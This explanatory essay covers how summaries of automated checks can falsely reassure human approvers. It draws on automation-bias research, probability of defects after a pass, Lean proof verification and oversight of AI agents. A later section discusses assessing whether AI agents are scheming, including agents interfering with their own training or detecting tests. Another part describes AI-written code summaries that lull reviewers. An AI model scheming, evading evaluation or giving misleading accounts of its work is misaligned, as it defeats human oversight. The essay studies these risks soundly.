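# Summarizing Automated Safety Checks for Human Approval Without False Reassurance

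## How a summary of checks can mislead the person who signs off

In many fields, some actions need a person's approval before they can go ahead. A reviewer approves a change before it enters a software product, a doctor signs a prescription, an executive clears a new AI model for release, and a user confirms that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser) may send a file. Automated checks have usually run by then. Here, a check is any automated test, scan, proof, alert system or AI evaluation that returns a result about the thing awaiting approval. The results can be thousands of lines long, so the approver mostly works from a summary, such as a percentage, a column of green ticks or a paragraph of prose.

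Summaries of automated checks are useful and hard to do without. The concern is limited to cases where the item under review is unsafe and the summary doesn't mention the defect, either because the checks missed it or because the summary left it out. An approver who has just read good news may then stop looking for the problems that human approval is meant to catch.

### Where information drops out

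Automated checks produce raw results, a person or program summarizes them, and the approver reads the summary and decides whether to sign off. Information can be lost at each step.

A check detects only the kinds of defect its designers anticipated, and it may itself be broken. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) traces the crash to a file with faulty content, which a bug in an automated validator had let through. The company said it deployed the file because of a stress test in March, a run of earlier deployments without trouble, and "trust in the checks". The stress test and the earlier deployments concerned other content of the same type, so only the validator had examined the file that went out.

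A check's result normally consists of a verdict, such as "pass" or "normal", and the evidence for it. Summaries tend to keep only the verdict, and even that can change before it reaches the person who signs off. On GitHub, where many teams review and merge code, a skipped job reports its status as "Success", and according to GitHub's *Status checks* it does not block a merge even if the team has made that check compulsory. The rule has a sensible purpose, since some checks are irrelevant to some changes. GitHub also keeps a separate "skipped" label, so a careful reader can probably find out what happened, but someone who only counts successes will miss it.

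A confident summary can lead a reviewer to read the work less carefully. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 software developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 at work. One survey respondent described merging a change after only skimming it, because the AI model that wrote the code had explained it confidently and added a tidy summary of the edge cases it had supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. This is one person's recollection, but it clearly describes how a reviewer can be misled.

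Finally, an approver can notice a problem and approve anyway. Latif and colleagues observed a developer who accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the AI's output and did not want to waste the money. Other approvers may be unable to intervene because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes, they see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

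### An invented release

Suppose a team planned 1,000 automated checks for a software release, but 40 did not run. Of the 960 that did, 955 passed and 5 failed. All five failures were among the ten checks on access permissions, the rules that determine who can read or change what. The approver receives a page with the headline "99.5% of checks passed".

The headline figure of 99.5% is accurate, but it is 955 divided by 960, which leaves out the forty missing checks. A tool that counted skipped checks as successes, as GitHub's rule does, would report the same figure, since 995 out of 1,000 is also 99.5%. The approver therefore cannot tell from the number whether those forty checks were left out or counted as passes. The page also does not show that half of the permission checks failed, and it would look the same if the five failures had been scattered across unrelated cosmetic features.

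### Names for what goes wrong

An approver who reads that headline and stops worrying about permissions has been falsely reassured, meaning they are more confident in safety than the check results justify. Either the results or their presentation can cause this. Medical screening offers a parallel. *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* reports on focus groups with people who had taken a stool test for hidden blood. Some understood that a negative result leaves a remaining risk of cancer, while others were surprised to learn that it was no guarantee. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* covers patients who were found to have bowel cancer after a negative test. They remembered the result as "an all clear" and had not questioned its reliability when the letter came, although the screening materials carried a disclaimer. Their memories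 may be unreliable, since they were recalling the result after a diagnosis. Most people in the focus groups did not think a negative result would stop them from seeing a doctor if symptoms persisted, so a false belief need not lead to a bad decision.

Automation bias is the behavior of using an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of searching for information oneself. It differs from false reassurance, which is a state of mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

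Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite other signs that it is wrong. Skitka counted any response to an unflagged event, even an incorrect one, as noticing the event. The distinction is somewhat less clear for an approval summary, because "99.5% passed" both contains no warning and suggests going ahead. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that imperfect decision aids produce both kinds of error. They also found that complacency about automation, a closely related problem, affects experts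 as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice.

Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have changed the decision. British law treats a decision about a person as fully automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes that involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), updated in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* requires involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, weigh the relevant data, and come in before the decision takes effect. The guidance does not govern software releases, but its criteria can be applied to them fairly easily. The examination only has to be capable of changing the decision, so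 a careful approver who receives only sound releases will approve them all without rubber-stamping.

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

The approver of the invented release might never open the list of failures, or she might open it, see all five, and approve anyway because 99.5% seems too high to question. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish these cases. Weak automation bias is following a system's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. Strong automation bias is following the cue while aware of that evidence. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as misplaced deference to a machine.

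The summary's designer can move the five failures to the top of the page, which may help an approver who would never have opened the list. This has no obvious effect on an approver who has already read the failures and decided to trust the machine over their own judgment.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the user is. They are responding to the objection that strong bias may not be a bias at all, since a person who is unsure of her own judgment and has seen the system do well might reasonably defer to it. Their criterion works as a definition but is less useful for diagnosing a single case, because reasonable reliance on a good system sometimes leads to a wrong answer. One of their examples is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue,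 with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved accuracy 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times, so the experts would have done slightly better to keep their own assessments.

A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is stronger evidence. Some players had privately judged that their partner was very unlikely to cooperate. Of these players, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labeled "AI" encouraged it. Advice labeled as a human expert's had no significant effect. Self-doubt does not easily explain this difference, because it would have made the human expert persuasive too.

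Jovchevski and colleagues also limit what an approver can fairly be held responsible for. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could have recognised it as contradictory, and not if poor design or an unreasonable workload made it impractical to find. If the five failures are on page 300 of a log and the approver has ten minutes, her approval is not automation bias on this definition, and the fault lies with whoever designed the log or set the time limit.

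Institutional pressure also falls outside the definition. The article cites a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers had little faith in tools that predict reoffending, yet preferred to use them because this made their decisions less professionally risky. Rewording a summary will not remove that incentive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also look for causes in the organisation, the user and the technical design. One of their cases is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those in charge preferred to believe in hundreds of thefts despite substantial evidence of errors in the system.

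### Attention, understanding and decisions

A better summary might direct the approver's attention to the part of the case that matters, improve her understanding so that she can explain what failed and what nobody tested, or improve her decisions. One of these improvements often doesn't lead to the next. She might study the permission failures without realising that strangers could read customers' files, or realise it and still approve because the deadline is tomorrow. A sufficiently alarming page might even prevent unsafe approvals without improving her understanding, by scaring her into refusing everything.

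*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an AI agent had completed its tasks correctly. For some tasks they saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and for others a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to evidence. When participants correctly caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Confidence also rose, most of all among participants who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect this was due to the green check marks, which followed the agent's own reasoning and so appeared even where the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement.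 The sample was very small, and the range of uncertainty around the time saving includes zero. Still, if a display makes people faster and more confident, a designer could easily mistake it for a success even when it barely improves their accuracy.

### Measuring a review

The most direct measure of a review is the unsafe approval rate, the share of items that should be refused but that the approver lets through. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable items approved, because anyone can score perfectly on unsafe approvals by refusing everything. Over-reliance, accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, tends to raise the unsafe rate, while under-reliance, rejecting the output when it is right, can lower the legitimate rate. Studies of error-finding also use a miss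 rate, the share of real defects that go unfound. Both checks and people have miss rates, so it matters which one is being reported.

A plain approval rate is much less informative than an unsafe approval rate, which is the share of unsafe releases that were approved. Two approvers could each receive 100 releases, two of them unsafe, and each approve 98. If one refuses the two unsafe releases and the other refuses two safe ones, their approval rates are identical, but their unsafe approval rates are 0% and 100%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly criticizes reports of how much AI-written code passes through human review, because the volume doesn't show how thorough the review was or whether the human ever changed a verdict.

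The time a person spends on a decision is also ambiguous, because a long review can mean either careful reading or getting lost in a log. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers use one of four displays to approve or deny an AI agent's requests, half of which were malicious. The quickest display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. Its users took a median of 16 seconds per decision and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a complete log of earlier events, the median was 39 seconds and the unsafe approval rate was 32.5%. With a display that assembled the same facts into a statement of the action's consequences, the median was 33 seconds and the rate was 24%. The log's users therefore took longer than the prompt's users and approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also took longer than the statement's users and approved more, although this second difference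 in approvals could be chance.

Researchers can also record what evidence people open. This at least shows whether they looked, which is the question in weak automation bias. But all twelve of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants consulted the agent's step-by-step record at some point, and they often checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, while missing errors elsewhere.

People's confidence means little unless we also know whether they were right, so Hossain and colleagues compare the two using the Brier score. They take the probability a person gives to being right, subtract 1 if the person was right or 0 if wrong, square the difference, and average the results over all answers. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

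### Too long to read, or someone's selection

Replacing a misleading summary with the full results does not solve the problem, because people do not read them or do not get enough out of them when they do. In Hossain's experiment, volunteers given the complete log, which contained every relevant fact, still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelms its readers. Only 25% of the developers Latif and colleagues surveyed said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 30% said they skim it or run it straight away. Those who read more carefully also reported accepting less code that later proved faulty, though all of the survey's findings are self-reported.

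Any shorter version, however, depends on someone's choices about what to include. A person or program chose to divide by 960 and to leave out permissions. Whoever makes these choices may badly want the release to go out. In the case of the developer who merged after a skim, the AI whose work was under review made them.

Hossain and colleagues take their statement of consequences from a separate monitor that records the agent's actions and doesn't use the agent's own account of them. They still call such a summary "a new point of trust", because a reader who no longer reconstructs the events depends on the monitor to have done so correctly. In a test without human reviewers on 120 cases that broke the user's rules, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Their answer is to link every claim to events the reader can inspect and to show where evidence is missing.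 That seems right, but the volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment cannot show how many of them would have caught a wrong one.

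## What a passed check establishes and what a summary removes

An accurate summary can still leave out what the approver needs to interpret it. The word "pass" gives the outcome of a check, but not how often the check misses defects, how common defects were before the check, or which kinds of defect it could have found.

### The chance of a defect after a pass

Let p be the prior chance of a defect, meaning the share of similar items that are defective before any check runs. The check passes a share m of the defective items (its miss rate) and a share s of the sound ones. Because checks raise false alarms, s is usually below 100%.

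Out of all items, a share pm is defective and passes, and a share (1 − p)s is sound and passes. An approver who sees a pass knows that the item belongs to one of these two groups, but not which. The chance that it is defective is the first group's share of the two combined:

chance of a defect after a pass = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

Suppose 5% of a team's releases contain a serious defect, the checks miss 20% of those, and 95% of sound releases pass. Out of 10,000 releases, 500 are defective and 100 of these pass, along with 9,025 of the 9,500 sound ones. So 100 of the 9,125 releases that pass are defective, or about 1.1%, down from 5% before the checks ran. If 30% of releases were defective, the same checks would leave a risk of about 8.3%. A pass on a rewritten login system can therefore deserve much less trust than a pass on a routine edit, even if the two look identical.

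The miss rate is also easy to underestimate. Teams tend to measure it on known defects, which are often the kinds the checks were built to find. Coverage is the share of possible defects that the checks could detect. Suppose 30% of defects lie outside coverage and the checks catch 95% of the rest. They then miss all of the 30% and 5% of the other 70%, so m = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5%, and the chance of a defect after a pass is about 1.8%. A reader who inferred a 5% miss rate from the 95% detection rate would calculate a chance of 0.3%.

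In this example, about nine in ten of the defects that get through are outside the checks' coverage, so perfecting the existing checks would lower the risk only from 1.8% to 1.6%. An approver with a spare hour would therefore do better to examine what the checks don't cover than to rerun them, but she can do this only if the summary lists those gaps.

Teams rarely know these numbers well, and they know coverage least well because nobody can list every possible defect. The formula is probably more useful for finding which unknown matters most than for producing a figure for the sign-off page.

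### How much a clean record proves

Teams often report test runs with no failures. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with the results.

If the true failure rate is 1%, each trial has a 99% chance of success, and the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. By convention, the upper bound on the failure rate is the rate q at which the chance of n clean trials in a row falls to 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that wants to exclude a failure rate above one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials.

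The rule is common in drug safety, where a clinical trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule uses only the number of trials and assumes that every failure is detected. If the tests detect only half of all failures, the limit after 300 clean trials is 2%.

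The trials are often not independent, either. A set of 300 test questions might consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each. If the wording makes little difference, the set is closer to 30 trials, and the limit is closer to 10%. Running a fully predictable program 300 times on the same input amounts to one trial. The trials must also resemble real use, which is doubtful if an AI model detects signs that it is being tested. Adding more trials of the same kind does not solve these problems.

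*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Subgroups are smaller, so the limits are looser. Even if all ten permission checks in the invented release had passed, ten independent trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. (The figure comes from the exact equation, since 3/n is too crude for such small numbers.)

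The same article also warns against the opposite mistake of treating the limit as an estimate, which can make an effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. A fair summary would give the number of trials and say that the results do not exclude a failure rate of up to 1%. It should not give the rate as 1%, and certainly not as zero.

### What an average hides

In the invented release, the headline pass rate was 99.5% even though half of the ten access permission checks failed. Those ten checks make up only about 1% of the total, so the headline rate would still have been 99.0% if all of them had failed. The team could raise it to 99.7% without fixing anything by adding another 1,000 cosmetic checks that pass.

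The average also omits the pattern of the failures. If five failures fell at random among 960 checks, the chance of all five landing on the ten permission checks would be about one in 27 billion. The failures almost certainly have a common cause, which may also affect permission rules that no check exercised. An approver who knew this might reasonably have somewhat less trust in the five permission checks that passed.

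A breakdown by area would reveal the problem if the areas were well chosen. If the team had filed the permission checks with 400 others under "server", the cluster would disappear again. Very fine breakdowns have a different drawback, because with enough small groups, some will look bad by chance.

### "Not run" and "unknown"

Because forty of the planned checks never ran, the pass rate on the full set could have been anywhere from 95.5% to 99.5%. A check that did not run provides no evidence about a defect, so with the earlier numbers, the approver should still put the chance of one at 5%. A reader who believed the check had passed would put it at 1.1%. Experiments would be needed to show whether people tend to take the lack of a result as good news.

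How much is missing also matters. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no resident reports a burglary, which is much more reassuring if 99% answered the question than if 10% did. The reason for the gap can also be informative. A check may have crashed or timed out because of the defect it would have found, so it is risky to assume that the missing checks would have passed as often as the others.

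Sometimes the gap arises in the summary itself. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) audited a project in which people and AI agents write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The main results of two parts of the project still depended on one unproved item in a shared list of 126. A simple query to the project's website returned at most 100 items and missed the unproved one, so both parts appeared to be finished although no check had malfunctioned.

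It isn't hard to summarize checks accurately. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Sutherland (2026) published a table of checks on it the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Several separate programs had already accepted the proof, but he listed two remaining checks as in progress. Counting them as passes would have been tempting, and it turned out that doing so would have been harmless, but a reader that day could not have known that.

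An "unknown" result is different from a "fail". *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses Lean to judge answers to mathematics problems and treats a missing proof as unresolved. Some proofs are missing because the search stopped before finding one, even though the statement was correct.

### When checks agree

How much assurance a second passed check adds depends on how often it misses the same defects as the first. If two checks each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of defects. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, the joint miss rate is m² + r × m(1 − m), where m is each check's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 12%, three times what a reader who assumed independence would expect.

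If 5% of releases are defective, as assumed earlier, passing a second, independent check would reduce the remaining risk from 1.1% to about 0.2%. Passing a second check with the same blind spots and false alarms would leave the risk at 1.1%, yet the summary would show two ticks in either case.

Two checks can also miss fewer errors together than independent checks would, if one tends to catch what the other misses. Even a rather limited check may therefore be worth adding if it tests something the others don't. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tested ways to verify that a mathematical statement written in Lean matches its source in ordinary language. It combined AI judges with a numerical check that computes values at sample points to see whether the statement holds. The numerical check can't be run on many statements, and it can easily miss an error at a point it doesn't sample.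 But in one collection of 400 problems, it flagged 41 statements that had been labeled correct, and expert review found real defects in all 41. AI judges had missed many of the defects that the numerical check found.

To make checks more independent, the people who maintain Lean recommend checking a proof with several separately written programs, hoping that no bug is common to all of them (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). There was a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner supervised the creation of a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that its algorithm is consistent. The remaining danger was a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so he used AI to translate the checker into Rust, a language that relies on different software. De Moura (2026) argues in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same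 bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Running both versions would not reveal a flaw in the algorithm they share, but the formal proof already covers the algorithm.

Independence is harder to arrange among AI judges. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses models from two different families in one of its audits so that their blind spots are less likely to overlap. *M2F* (2026) does not count a model's approval as a guarantee, because AI reviewers can fail in the same way. Only a human expert's audit decides whether its formal statements are faithful. This second policy is safer but takes far more human time, and human reviewers also share biases.

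### Correct results and an overconfident assessment

The same problem arises on a larger scale when people combine many research results into one judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent sabotages the research and no individual result is wrong.

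They argue that nobody can safely give an agent the chance to cause serious harm just to see whether it does, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Each result carries some uncertainty about what it implies for the real agent. These uncertainties are correlated because the studies use the same methods and assumptions, the AI researchers have the same training, and the human reviewers have the same biases. Anyone who combines the results as if they were independent will be too confident.

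Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new agent is not scheming, which all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but some invented ones show how much the shared theory matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. A safe agent always produces a reassuring result, and a scheming agent does so half the time. If the ten papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and even a thousand more reassuring papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

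There is some evidence that the measurement problem is real. Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, that its models were not capable of scheming. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports, from an analysis of that argument, that the test tasks only weakly confirmed its stronger claims that the models lacked the stealth and awareness of their situation that would matter in deployment.

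An obvious reply is to model the correlations, for example with the Bayesian belief networks that Bowkis and colleagues mention. These diagrams record how the probability of each claim depends on others. In the invented example, even a rough allowance for a shared assumption makes the estimate much better. Adding one node for "the theory is correct" raises the chance of scheming from a misleading 0.1% to 9%. The 10% chance that the theory is wrong is a guess, but even a guess of 1% would give about 1.1%, ten times the naive figure.

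However, the reply covers only assumptions that somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. An assessor might instead ask an AI agent to pick a few key papers, which leaves fewer correlations to model. But the assessor then has to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter, as with any summary.

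The argument is conceptual and leaves measuring how well AI agents combine correlated evidence to future work. It establishes that the number of favorable results is a poor guide to safety, but not how overconfident a real assessment would be. Meanwhile, an approver can ask which single assumption, if false, would undermine most of the results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers ask the developer which parts of its case are weakest, ideally after forming their own view. DeepMind's case included no analysis of how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed.

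### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the approver

A formal proof avoids much of this. It covers every case of the statement it proves, so it involves no sampling error or averaging. A small program called a kernel verifies each step, and after several independent kernels have accepted a proof, a logical error is extremely unlikely. The approver still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

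Even here, the display can omit information. Lean's editor puts two blue ticks beside a proved theorem. According to the manual, the ticks appear even if another result that the theorem depends on contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A separate command lists everything the proof assumes, which reveals the gap. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, the manual recommends a stricter procedure. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement, and a tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

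The Riemann hypothesis is close to the ideal case. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that it was certified within about a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two tools confirmed that the new proof was of that exact statement, and several kernels accepted it. Only the short statement and its definitions needed human judgment, and experts had already vetted them.

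Usually no vetted statement exists beforehand, and an AI model often writes both the statement and the proof. OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026 included Lean code for about 290 results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" in a summary could easily assume so.

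The statement that passes a check may be narrower than the intended one. Mickus and Petkevičius use the example of the inequality that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for numbers that are zero or greater. A version that requires both numbers to be at least 1 also passes the checker but does not establish the original claim. Lean's conventions can also silently change a statement's meaning. In one AI session they studied, Lean evaluated the exponent 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so 12 to the power 1/7 came out as 1.

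A statement can also be true merely because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Mei and Douglas found such a theorem about the zeros of a special function. Its proof was valid but established nothing about those zeros. Every AI judge they tried accepted the statement as a faithful translation. Mei and Douglas caught the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing that the proof still worked.

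Estimates of how often formal statements are unfaithful to their source vary widely. In the Lean-as-judge study, only about 43% of the proved statements captured the problem they came from, an estimate that depends on one person's audit of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement asserted only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. *Fyan* (2026) describes a re-examination of 300 formal statements in which 56 were relabelled from consistent with their source to inconsistent, under a strict criterion. The human audit for M2F, by contrast, found nothing to correct in the statements it covered. Unfaithful translation is evidently common in some systems and avoidable in others, so an approver needs to know whether anyone audited the statements she is reviewing.

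The number of proved items does not show whether the main claims were proved in full. In the project that Mickus and Petkevičius audited, 87.9% of the entries were labelled "Proved". Of its ten main goals, five had that label with nothing left open, and only three of these established the full claim. The other two proved special cases with fixed numbers. On another goal, an AI model produced 21 valid theorems, none of which helped prove the remaining step. One person did the audit, so another auditor might grade some cases differently.

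AI judges can help compare statements with their sources, but they need the same scrutiny as other checks. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) built a tool that sorts each result in a paper into one of five states, from fully formalized to missing, instead of giving a pass or fail. They tried it with two AI models on 98 items, and the models were right 91.8% and 92.5% of the time. Mickus and Petkevičius note a large difference behind these similar averages. When the first model called an item fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the statement was weaker than the original. The second never made this mistake but recognized only about half of the items that really were formalized.

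Mei and Douglas report the share of accepted statements that are wrong, which is the chance that a statement that passes is defective. On their own set of 471 statements, a single AI judge accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). Their combination of checks accepted 105, of which five were wrong (4.8%). Those five were only 1.7% of the faulty statements in the set. They were a larger share of the accepted statements because 61% of the set was faulty and the checks also rejected 45% of the correct statements. In a library with fewer errors, a smaller share of the statements accepted by the same checks would be wrong.

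The approver should also ask what she wants to rely on. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the proof used the wrong factors. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors and returned a valid proof. The researchers also found milder mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate needs four extra derivatives in OpenAI's paper but five in the Lean version. They do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper has to check that step separately.

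A complete proof reduces what a person has to read. Mickus and Petkevičius note that once the kernel has accepted the whole proof, nobody needs to audit the intermediate results, because an odd or trivial step cannot make the final statement false. The audit can focus on the final statement, the definitions it uses and anything still unproved. For software, that material could be about a page long. If a team proved that only authorized users can open a customer's file, the approver would still need to check how the statement defines "authorized" and whether it assumes that the login system identifies people correctly.

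## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automated aids

An approver may know that a summary has gaps and still not investigate them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, usually by giving volunteers an aid that is mostly right and a reliable way to check it, then observing what they do when the aid fails.

### The simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Eighty students flew a basic simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the others had only the map and gauges. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with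 the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

The students could have avoided these errors by glancing at another part of the screen. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. According to Skitka's report to NASA, which evidently describes the same experiment in more detail, every student with the aid remembered that the instruments were accurate. On average, they also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can apparently doubt a tool and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this after the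 flights, so it is hard to know whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They made about six more errors on the twelve events where the aid was silent or wrong, but about eleven fewer on the other 88. On these figures, the aid does net harm only if an error on one of the twelve is at least 1.8 times as harmful as a routine one. If the aid failed on one event in a hundred and people behaved the same way, the ratio would have to be about 24. A missed defect in a medicine or a login system can easily be that much worse than a routine error, so a better average score isn't enough to show that an aid has made approvals safer.

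### Reminders, second reviewers and accountability

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested some obvious remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training also varied. Some students learned that they could check the aid, others learned that they must, and others learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

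None of these measures detectably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of a possible six. Only the training about the errors themselves reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary instructions to 2.59. The second student and the "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect on either kind of error.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a sign-off page by adding a reminder or another signature. However, the test was not very favorable to a second reviewer, because the co-pilots had many multiplication problems to do and only the pilots could press the buttons. Two people who examined a case separately and then compared notes might do better, although it is realistic for a second signatory to have plenty of other work.

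Holding people accountable can reduce their errors when they use automated aids, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them answer for their speed or how well they tracked the target did not reduce errors in this way. Judging approvers by turnaround time may therefore not make them more careful.

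The result does not carry over directly to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's demand adds little, or conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

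In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. The study is small, but it adds some support to the idea that accountability can protect people against a poor aid.

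### How attention fails

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias largely in terms of attention. The simplest failure of attention is collecting less information when an aid is available. Experiments in simulated process control recorded which readings participants opened, and many participants accepted a computer's diagnosis without opening everything they needed to verify it. In prescribing, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) similarly found in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* that medical students opened the relevant drug reference in 15% of cases with faulty alerts, compared with 47% with no alerts.

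Some participants in the process control experiments viewed all the readings that contradicted the computer and still followed it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". It is difficult to tell from a log whether such a person failed to take in the information or took it in and deferred to the computer. People also overlook things without automation, so it isn't always the cause. Among medical students who opened the right reference, 46% of those who had received a faulty alert still missed the error, as did 35% of those who had received no alerts.

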